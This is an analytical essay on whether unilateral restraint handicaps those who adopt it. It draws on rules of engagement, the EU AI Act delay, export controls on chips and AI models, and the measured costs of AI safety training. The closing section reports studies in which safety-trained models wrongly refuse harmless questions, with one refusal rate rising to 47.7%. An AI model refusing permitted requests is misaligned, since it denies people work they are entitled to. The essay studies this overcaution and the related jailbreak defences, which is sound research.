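Rules of engagement are a military's orders on when its soldiers may use force. They are often stricter than the law of war, so a commander can loosen them without breaking any treaty.

In May 2009 an American air strike on the Afghan village of Granai killed dozens of civilians. In July General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of American and NATO forces, issued a tactical directive that allowed air strikes and artillery fire on homes only under narrow conditions. Troops could still call for them in self-defence if they had no other way to counter the threat. McChrystal conceded that holding fire carried risks for his troops, but he argued that alienating the population would create far greater ones. Studies of civilian casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan partly support him.

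The soldiers who bore the risk were often not the ones who benefited. A platoon that goes without an air strike is in danger immediately, but any fall in insurgent attacks comes weeks later and may help a different unit. Many soldiers complained that the rules were getting Americans killed.

The battle of Ganjgal became the best-known example. In September 2009 insurgents ambushed American advisers and Afghan troops near that village, and officers at a nearby base refused repeated requests for artillery. Five Americans died, one later of his wounds. A reporter who was with the advisers wrote that the officers had cited the new rules. But military investigators blamed negligent leadership at the base, where senior officers had been absent from the operations centre. The directive allowed fire in self-defence, so the officers on duty seem to have applied it more strictly than McChrystal's wording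 required.

Critics also pointed to American deaths, which rose from 155 in 2008 to about 500 in 2010. Over the same period the number of American troops roughly tripled, and they moved into more dangerous districts. Roadside bombs caused a large share of the deaths, and looser rules on air strikes would have prevented few of those deaths. The rise is therefore poor evidence that the directive led to more American deaths, although it doesn't rule that out. The United Nations counted 828 civilians killed by Afghan government and international forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010.

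General David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal in the summer of 2010, had promised senators that he would look at the complaints. In August he issued a revised directive that kept strict limits on strikes where civilians might be present. It reaffirmed the right of self-defence and forbade lower commanders to add restrictions without his approval. Petraeus treated the handicap as the result of officers applying the rules too cautiously. If he was right, the army could remove much of the handicap without giving up the restraint. AI companies could have the same problem if staff who fear blame refuse more than the company's policy requires.

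Pete Hegseth objects to the restrictions themselves. In *The War on Warriors* (2024), written before he became defence secretary, he said he had told the platoon he led in Iraq to disregard a military lawyer's advice on when they could shoot a man carrying a rocket launcher. On 30 September 2025 he told hundreds of generals and admirals that American forces would no longer fight with "stupid rules of engagement", and promised "maximum lethality". He gave no figures for soldiers lost or battles prolonged because of the old rules.

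Some military lawyers have made a more careful case for loosening them. In 2021 Charles Pede, then the US Army's top lawyer, and his colleague Peter Hayden warned that two decades of fighting insurgents had led soldiers to mistake strict policies for legal requirements. They argued that commanders fighting another large army would have to strike much faster and with less information. A limit that helped in Afghan villages could be a handicap in such a war. Their forecast about future wars isn't evidence that McChrystal's limits failed in Afghanistan.

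### The delay of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and places duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in law enforcement or built into cars and toys. It also regulates general-purpose models, which include frontier AI.

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system priced at €170,000, and that verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The total looked affordable, at 5% to 9% of the system's price. The law also covers foreign companies that sell in Europe, so competitors in that market face the same rules. Its supporters expected it to encourage people to use AI by making AI more trustworthy.

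By 2025 European leaders were more worried about falling behind the United States and China. In February the American vice president, JD Vance, attacked "excessive" European regulation. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) reported that in July 46 executives, including those of Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI company Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's rules. In their letter, on the website of the EU AI Champions Initiative, they warned that unclear and overlapping rules endangered both European AI developers and the ability of other industries to use AI "at the scale required by global competition". They gave no figures for what the AI Act cost or how much business European companies had lost.

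Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness shaped the debate, supported pausing the AI Act's high-risk rules. Draghi (2025), in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, cited research showing that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, had raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20% compared with American ones. He gave no such figure for the AI Act and said its first bans had taken effect without major complications. He noted that American developers had produced 40 large foundation models in the previous year, Chinese developers 15 and European developers 3. The AI Act can hardly explain most of that gap, because none of its rules applied before February 2025. Draghi listed other causes of Europe's weakness, including industrial electricity prices more than double those in the United States.

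In 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), more than forty organisations and academics opposed any delay and wrote that there was no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary or would work. They called the protection of rights Europe's "real competitive advantage", but they did not measure that advantage either.

At first the European Commission was not ready to grant a general delay, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. But on 19 November 2025 it proposed one as part of a package to simplify digital laws. According to its *Digital Omnibus* (2025), officials presented simplification to member states as "a support tool to EU competitiveness".

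The European Commission then estimated in *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) that the package would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that total also covers changes to privacy, data and cybersecurity laws. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticises the calculation for counting savings and ignoring costs. For example, the Commission counted the €222.75 million a year it expected companies to save if they no longer had to ensure that their staff understood AI, but not what governments would spend on encouraging such training instead. The centre also argues that looser rules could strengthen the American companies that already dominate the market. The savings don't show how much ground, if any, European companies would have lost to foreign rivals without the changes.

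Another reason for delay, unrelated to rivals, was that the technical standards weren't ready. Companies were supposed to follow these standards to show that their high-risk systems complied. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standards only in October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the delay law, legislators blamed the late standards and the late appointment of national regulators for a compliance burden "heavier than expected". But according to the 5Rights letter, industry, which does much of the work on standards, was itself mainly responsible for their lateness.

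Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). It voted on 16 June 2026 and the member states' governments followed on 29 June, as a footnote in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states. The amendments came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply. As of December 2026, the law stands as follows:

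| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Bans on "unacceptable-risk" AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most other rules, and enforcement | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or of children | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as law enforcement | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, previously 2 August 2027 |

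The executives had also asked for a pause in the duties on general-purpose models, but the EU kept its rules for frontier AI on schedule and postponed those for particular uses of AI. A high-risk system already on the market when the postponed rules start to apply is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The postponement therefore gives companies 12 to 16 more months to release products that may never have to comply with them.

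Some critics wanted the EU to loosen the law further. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the law still demands too much of high-risk systems. But the EU postponed the high-risk rules before they applied to anybody, so both she and the law's defenders were arguing about predicted effects. The delay also meant researchers had to wait longer to measure the actual effects.

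### Biological weapons, a restraint that lasted

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would unilaterally give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive option, but the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, favoured giving it up.

Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons added little to what the country already had. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, their effect depends on the weather, and they can spread to the side that releases them. The United States could also deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Nixon said that if anybody used germs against the country, "we'll nuke 'em", according to his speechwriter William Safire.

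The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who lobbied the White House, also argued that biological weapons are cheap, so they could give a poor country some of the destructive power that only rich ones could otherwise afford. A nuclear superpower would therefore gain if everybody came to regard them as illegitimate. Renouncing them also offered Nixon a political benefit, because he could make a dramatic concession to protesters who were attacking the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, while keeping both.

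Nixon's advisers may have underrated biological weapons. In trials in the Pacific in the 1960s, American researchers had infected caged monkeys over large areas of sea. Soviet leaders evidently thought such weapons worth having. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans their development and possession, in 1972, but soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. The treaty had no inspections that could have exposed the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat.

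The American example did not persuade the Soviet Union to stop, perhaps because Soviet officials never believed that the Americans had stopped. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were hiding their own programme. The historian and former diplomat Raymond Garthoff suggested that American intelligence had encouraged this belief by feeding the Soviets false information.

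The United States nevertheless kept to its decision after a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989 and described the programme, and after President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. The Soviet Union had gained a class of weapons that the United States lacked, but this would have been a handicap only if Soviet leaders could have used them without fear of nuclear retaliation, and nobody ever tested that. The case is also a weaker test of restraint than it looks, because firm proof arrived only as the Cold War was ending. If Pasechnik had defected in 1975, the Joint Chiefs would have had a much stronger argument for starting again.

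### Why some limits came to look expensive

A rival's refusal to accept the same limit doesn't explain these changes of mind by itself. Russia was outside the mine ban when its neighbours joined, and the Taliban were not observing American rules of engagement in 2009. In the case of mines, governments came to think it more likely that they would have to fight, and Russia's conduct in Ukraine mattered mainly as evidence of that.

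Norway also borders Russia but decided to stay in the Ottawa Convention. Its border is short and lies in the far north, so mines may be less useful there than along Finland's. But Norwegian ministers also argued that leaving would weaken the stigma against the weapon, a consequence the departing governments were willing to accept.

The value of an abandoned weapon depends on what can replace it. Nixon thought the United States didn't need biological weapons because it had nuclear ones. Finland gained nuclear-armed allies when it joined NATO in 2023, but two years later it still decided it needed anti-personnel mines. An ally's promise is a poorer substitute than a weapon of one's own, and a threat of nuclear retaliation is less believable as a response to infantry crossing a forest than to a deliberate epidemic.

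The officials who loosened the limits in these three reversals did not publish any measurement of how much advantage they had lost to a rival. They may still have been right, since a government that waits for proof that it needs mines may not get it until it is invaded. The EU was under less pressure of that kind and could have applied its high-risk rules to a few sectors first to see how burdensome they were.

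These four cases were chosen because they are well known, so they can't show how often states abandon their limits. About 160 countries remain in the Ottawa Convention, and most of them have no hostile neighbour to make them reconsider.

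## Export controls: what the state that imposes them loses and gains

Those governments never published a figure for how far their limits had set them back. Losses from export controls are better documented, because a company that loses a customer usually knows how much that customer was spending. Export controls also resemble the situation that opponents of unilateral restraint describe, in which a state forbids its own firms to sell something that firms elsewhere can still sell.

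An export control differs from a safety commitment in its purpose. A company that delays a model until its safeguards are ready wants to prevent harm from its own product, and any advantage to its rivals is an unwanted side effect. A state that blocks chip sales wants to slow its rival down, so it may count the control as a success even if its own firms lose billions, provided that the rival loses more of what matters. Those firms also did not choose the control. Export controls can therefore show how much business foreign competitors gain from a one-sided limit, but not whether customers reward a company for restraint it chose itself.

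### Satellites after 1999

In the 1990s American companies often launched satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. After several of these rockets failed, engineers from two American companies, Loral and Hughes, helped investigate. Members of Congress feared that their advice would also improve Chinese missiles, which use similar technology. From March 1999, a new law put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as weapons, regardless of the buyer.

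Even a French or Canadian customer then had to wait for a State Department licence, and a foreign satellite with controlled American parts needed American permission to fly on a Chinese rocket. The European manufacturer Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, responded by offering satellites it advertised as free of such parts.

By one widely quoted count, American manufacturers' share of the commercial market averaged 83% before 1999 and had fallen to about 50% by 2008. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, estimated that they lost about $21 billion between 1999 and 2009. In a 2007 survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force, space companies attributed $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales over four years to the controls. That is about $600 million a year, less than a third of the trade group's annual average.

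American companies might have lost much of this share anyway. In the late 1990s they built Iridium and Globalstar, two large satellite networks for mobile phones, which temporarily raised their share of the market. Both networks then went bankrupt, the telecommunications bubble burst, and orders for large satellites collapsed. So few contracts were left that a handful could change a country's share considerably. European manufacturers had also been improving their satellites before the rule changed.

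Officials could relax the controls without settling that dispute, because they only needed to know whether the controls were protecting anything. Congress asked the Defense and State departments to assess the risks, and in April 2012 they reported that most communications satellites contained nothing that needed such strict protection. Foreign companies already sold comparable satellites, so the controls put American manufacturers at a disadvantage with little benefit to security. In January 2013 Congress let the president loosen them, and in November 2014 most commercial satellites moved to a less restrictive list. The United States kept its ban on satellite exports to China and on Chinese launches, so it mainly gave up the restrictions that hindered sales to friendly countries.

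### Encryption until 2000

For most of the 1990s the United States also restricted exports of strong encryption, so that its intelligence agencies could read foreign messages. Mass-market software sold abroad could generally use keys of at most 40 bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so the 128-bit keys allowed at home were vastly stronger. In 1995 a researcher in France used about 120 workstations to break a 40-bit message from Netscape's web browser in eight days.

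Software companies warned that foreign customers would buy elsewhere. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, predicted that the controls on encryption would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. In 1996 a National Research Council panel had much more cautiously suggested a loss of at least a few hundred million dollars a year. Losses were hard to count because few customers bought encryption by itself. If a foreign bank chose a competitor's database system, weak encryption in the American one might or might not have been the reason.

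There was firmer evidence that customers could buy encryption elsewhere. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and at least 167 of those products used strong encryption. The count didn't measure how well the products worked or sold, but it weakened the argument that American controls kept foreigners from getting strong encryption. By then the American company RSA had opened an Australian subsidiary that could sell strong encryption without an American licence.

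Officials had meanwhile tried a compromise that allowed exports of encryption with 56-bit keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. In September 1999 the Clinton administration announced that it would let companies export encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review, and it issued the rules in January 2000.

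The foreign products and the broken key were part of the reason. Online shopping also needed secure connections, more than 250 members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to end the controls, and an appeals court had ruled in May 1999 that restrictions on publishing encryption code violated free speech. It is impossible to tell how much each mattered.

American software companies went on to dominate world markets, either because the controls ended in time or because they had never done as much damage as the companies feared. The controls also did harm that the forecasts left out. Many programs supported the weak export version of encryption for years afterward, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers and websites, including some US government sites, into using it.

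### What American suppliers lost

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines how American companies are affected when their government restricts sales to a particular Chinese customer. The researchers collected the dates on which the Commerce Department added Chinese organisations to its control lists, the best known of which is the Entity List. An American firm needs a licence to send certain goods to an organisation on that list, and officials usually refuse to grant one. The researchers used supply-chain records to identify the American firms that had been selling to each listed organisation, and compared them with firms of similar size in the same industry that exported to China but had no listed customers.

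The study covered 250 listings that affected 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022. In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5% relative to the returns predicted from the rest of the market, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion in total. Over the following years, the suppliers' revenue was 8.6% lower than it would otherwise have been, and their employment was 6.6% lower. Banks lent them less and charged them more. Their capital spending did not fall significantly, which is some evidence against the claim that controls make firms invest less, although the study did not measure research spending.

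Suppliers also pulled back from Chinese customers that the government had not listed. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with these customers than similar firms did, and formed at least 60% fewer new ones with Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers feared these customers would pass goods on to listed companies or be listed themselves. The suppliers went further than the restriction required, as officers in Afghanistan did with the rules on air strikes. Within three years, the suppliers had not made up for the lost customers at home or in allied countries.

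The listed Chinese companies found new suppliers in China. Revenue also rose at suppliers outside the United States that already sold to them, especially those based in countries allied with the United States. ASML, a Dutch manufacturer of chipmaking machines, sold more to listed Chinese companies for years, until the Dutch government imposed its own restrictions. The controls were therefore a competitive handicap for the American suppliers.

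The revenue analysis could exaggerate the average loss because it excludes 17 of 156 cases, in which the government had listed the same Chinese customer several times and the first listing hadn't caused the worst fall in the supplier's shares. The researchers report similar but less precise results when they include every case. Investors may also have sold shares because they expected a wider trade conflict. The study doesn't measure whether the replacement suppliers' products were as good, or how much safer the controls made the United States.

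### Nvidia and the Chinese market

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, has had to adapt to repeated policy changes, some restricting its sales to China and others reopening them.

| Date | American decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on sales of the most advanced AI chips to China | Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese customers |
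| October 2023 | Ban extended to the slower versions | Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments |
| July 2025 | Officials agreed to license the H20 | Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it |
| December 2025 | President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the stronger H200 | China had bought none by spring 2026, but shipments followed later in the year |
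| November 2026 | New licence rules for chips sent to five other countries and for remote computing | Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China |

When the government reversed its block on the H20 chip, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that "we're not necessarily cutting everything off from China", according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks. He was less worried about a small Chinese app running on American chips than about larger uses. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had already called the controls a failure. In May 2025 he said they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50% and encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips faster. He also argued that the United States would benefit if developers everywhere built AI on American hardware.

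Chinese policy caused some of the lost sales. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China had bought none of the newly permitted chips by that spring. He explained that the Chinese Communist Party apparently preferred to support domestic manufacturers, even if this meant near-term shortages. A government that wants to replace American chips may turn them down even when Washington allows their sale.

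Nvidia eventually shipped $2.4 billion of data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In November the company said it had stopped these shipments although it had American approval, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

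Those sales were only about 2% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives total revenue of $115.8 billion, about double the year before. China once supplied at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If it still had, and sales elsewhere had been the same, Nvidia would have sold about $26 billion of data-centre products there in the quarter. That figure probably overstates the loss, because Nvidia has often had more orders than it could fill, so some chips for China would have come out of other customers' deliveries.

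The suppliers in the New York Fed study lost customers they couldn't replace, while Nvidia lost a large market during a worldwide shortage of its product. Its finances therefore provide little evidence that the controls have already weakened it, but they don't settle Huang's argument about the longer term. Xiang Ligang, an industry expert quoted by Tao and Chi, expects Nvidia to face stronger competition in China as more developers adapt their software to Chinese chips, even if Washington eases the rules.

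### Do the controls weaken American firms or preserve their lead?

Long (2025) argues against the controls in *Decoupling Risks*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Chip companies pay for research out of their sales, so a company that loses the Chinese market has less to spend on its next product. Long estimates that American firms would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year if they stopped selling semiconductors to China altogether. South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms would gain $62 billion between them, and firms in mainland China $9 billion.

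Long's figures are for a complete break with China, which is far broader than controls on advanced AI chips. They also suggest that most of the handicap would be against competitors in friendly countries. If those countries adopted the same controls, their firms could not take American firms' customers, but Chinese manufacturers would have more of their home market to themselves. Sellers would be closer to sharing a common rule, but it still would not bind the United States' main rival.

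Supporters of the controls care more about what China has been unable to buy. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that without the controls, the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China. It quotes Wang Qi, a vice-president at the Chinese technology company Tencent, who said in May 2025 that the shortage of graphics chips and computing power was the most severe problem his industry faced. An executive in his position has little reason to invent a shortage, but he has reason to emphasise one if he wants Washington to lift the controls.

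Chinese manufacturers have not filled the gap. The Decoder reports an estimate that chips from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would provide only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027. The percentage could fall because Nvidia's output grows faster, even if Huawei doesn't make fewer chips. The estimate leaves out other Chinese manufacturers and appears in a policy paper by Anthropic, which favours strict controls and competes with Chinese AI companies.

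Brookings attributes the shortage partly to the controls, but also to the lower performance and limited supply of Chinese chips and the much larger sums that American companies can raise. Chinese companies have responded by making their models more efficient. They have also used smuggled chips and rented computing power in foreign data centres, which the American rules of November 2026 try to restrict. These responses make the controls less effective, but Chinese companies would have little reason to resort to them if they could easily get enough chips at home.

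Both sides can be right, because one counts American companies' sales and the other compares the two countries' computing power. *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, a working paper that models trade in technology, finds that the United States has reason to impose controls only if it values national security as well as its people's consumption. The argument over AI chips is therefore partly about how much a lead in AI improves national security, which sales figures don't measure.

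### When the controlled product was an AI model

In June 2026 the Commerce Department extended export controls beyond chips to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department ordered the company to suspend access for foreign nationals, including those who work at Anthropic. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the department relied partly on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

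The US ban on exporting Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models began on 12 June, and Anthropic withdrew them from all its customers, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the ban on 30 June, after the company added safeguards. Anthropic had restored access worldwide by 1 July, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

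In this case an export control worked much like a safety rule for one company. It lasted 18 days, and the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to vetted partners, so the episode is weak evidence about what a long restriction on a single company would do. The handicap could have been severe if a rival had been free to take Anthropic's customers for a year.

### How far ahead the United States is

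Estimates of the American lead differ partly because they measure different things. One measure is how long ago the best American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. In May 2026 Axios reported a Commerce Department analysis that put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the American frontier. The gap may have changed since then, and the estimate covers only models that developers have released or allowed others to test.

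Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, estimated in October that the United States had about nine times as much AI computing power as China but only a few months' lead in research. He considers the computing advantage more important, because a country with more computing power can run more experiments, AI researchers and AI workers.

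Research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that the leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. By that reasoning, the American lab could match the Chinese lab's speed with about 29% of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security or serving customers.

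The comparison also applies to countries. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine, and each spends half a unit on research. The United States would then have 8.5 units left for running AI in its economy and armed forces, 17 times as much as China. This is only arithmetic, and it treats American computing power as a single pool, although American companies don't share their chips. Parrack himself considers the objection that China might pool its computing power in one project while the United States could not.

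Ordinary safety rules would only slightly reduce America's lead in computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold advantage and estimates that safety advocates' demands would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. A 2% loss would leave the advantage at about 9.8-fold. The estimate is informal and does not cover a unilateral slowdown, which would reduce the lead much more.

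### The lead as room to slow down

In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that American companies slow down to give safety work time to keep up. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei's essay also called for Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres.

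Amodei connects the two policies through the American lead. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes his argument that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of their rivals in authoritarian states. If they slow down more, he warns, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He had similarly told ChinaTalk, after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, that his worries about a race and his support for export controls "aren't really opposed", because he was worried about a race in which the two countries were equally matched.

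A country's lead limits how long it can slow down before its rival catches up. Suppose that American companies are eight months ahead of Chinese companies and that both advance at the same speed. If the Americans halve their speed, they lose half a month of their lead every month. The lead lasts 16 months, which gives safety researchers eight extra months. If China can buy more chips and advances a quarter faster as a result, the lead lasts less than 11 months and the researchers gain only a little over five. In this simple example, export controls reduce what the United States loses by slowing down alone, because China catches up less quickly.

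The reasoning resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. But the reasoning depends on what kind of lead matters. If Parrack is right about computing power, American companies could slow their research for longer than eight months without losing their advantage, because they could speed up again or run far more copies of their models. He also thinks pacing might cause no overall delay if it prevented accidents, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

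A lead in research can also disappear without any slowdown. China could steal an American model's files or train its own models on that model's answers, and Parrack warns that this could erase much of the lead overnight. American companies are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state. If they used part of a slowdown to improve their security, the slowdown might preserve more of the lead than it gave up.

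David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argued in September that slowing down would let adversaries without similar qualms catch up, Berkowitz reports. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't just stop, but objects that Amodei never says which capability China would lead in, by how much or for how long. A better chatbot would not give China control of the battlefield if China lacked the factories, energy and trained soldiers to use the technology. Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead might tempt Beijing to act before the advantage became permanent.

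Chinese officials and commentators have rejected the combination of coordination with China and export controls against it. The commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan. Xiang Ligang pointed out that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while he asks for restrictions meant to hold China back. Amodei nevertheless repeated in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the United States should seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

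American officials think the US lead in AI helps them negotiate. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that Beijing was interested in discussing AI safeguards because the United States was ahead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. He recommends threatening to throttle China's progress to get a deal that slows both countries. The threat would work only if Chinese leaders believed that the United States would ease its controls in return, and repeated changes in US policy on Nvidia's chips give them reason to doubt how long any promise would last.

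## What AI safeguards cost and earn when measured

Governments impose export controls, but AI companies choose many of their safeguards themselves. Researchers can measure part of a safeguard's cost by testing the same model with and without it. That cost is a competitive handicap only if rivals do without the safeguard.

The largest developers share at least one safeguard. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave 19 models 15 biology prompts that any careful model should refuse. Eight models refused at least 95% of the time: four from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese company Moonshot. Another seven refused between 9% and 73% of the time. Any cost of training a model to refuse such requests therefore falls on Anthropic's main rivals as well as on Anthropic.

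### Performance

At first, the training that made models safer also made them more useful. In 2022 OpenAI used people's ratings of answers to teach its model GPT-3 to follow instructions. Raters preferred a version trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The versions trained this way also made up facts less often. They did worse on some standard language tests, but OpenAI recovered most of that loss by mixing in some of the original training.

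The alignment tax looked much larger in models that reason step by step before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open reasoning model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with short refusals. The share of harmful questions that it answered harmfully fell from 60.4% to 0.8%. But its average score on three math and science tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, lower than the underlying model scored before it was trained to reason. When the training examples included long reasoning before each refusal, the average fell only to 56.3%, but the model still answered 30.8% of harmful questions harmfully.

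Later studies suggest that much of this loss came from crude training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes rewriting the safety examples to resemble the model's own reasoning. Average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% higher after training on the rewritten examples than after training on the original short refusals. The less the examples resembled the model's own reasoning, the more ability the model lost.

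Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three models for safety by keeping their original parameters fixed and learning only a small adjustment to them. The models became about as safe as fully retrained ones and reasoned almost as well as before. The 14-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at coding, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved on every test. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test the models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

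In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on safety and reasoning problems together, and removed the part of each safety update that would have made reasoning worse. On average across five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, their 7-billion-parameter model lost less than a point and their 14-billion-parameter model gained half a point. Differences this small may be due to chance, since one of the tests has only 30 questions and one more correct answer raises its score by 3.3 points. The smaller model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, still fell by six points.

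That model also refused more harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, with its refusal rate rising from 4.7% to 47.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training lowered the rate to 22.3%. The published reasoning results appear to come from the version with the 47.7% rate, because the safety scores match. A buyer who looked only at the mathematics scores would not notice the increase in refusals.

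Easy tests can also miss a loss of usefulness. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) examines a safety-training method for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The method's developers had reported hardly any loss, but on harder tasks with several steps, the success rate of the small open model Qwen3-4B fell from 64% to 17% after the training.

| Study | Model and safety training | Test | Before | After |
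|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B, short refusals | Mathematics and science, average | 63.4% | 32.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B, reasoned refusals | Mathematics and science, average | 63.4% | 56.3% |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, joint training | Five tests, average | 65.5% | 64.8% |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, joint training | LiveCodeBench | 39.8% | 33.7% |
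| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, joint training | Five tests, average | 73.4% | 73.8% |
| *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* | Qwen3-4B, agent safety training | Multi-step tool use | 64% | 17% |

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of this research, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other. Most of these experiments used small open models and added safety at the end. Frontier companies don't release the same model with and without its safety training, so outsiders can't measure how much usefulness their models lose. A company that trains for safety throughout may lose less usefulness than a university team that adds it last.

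### Running costs and wrongful refusals

Companies also run filters alongside their models to block dangerous conversations, such as those that might help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers. An early prototype needed a lot of computing power and refused too many harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The version Anthropic announced in February 2025 reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it needed 23.7% more computing power than the model alone and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the next version, acknowledges that these drawbacks had limited the system's use.

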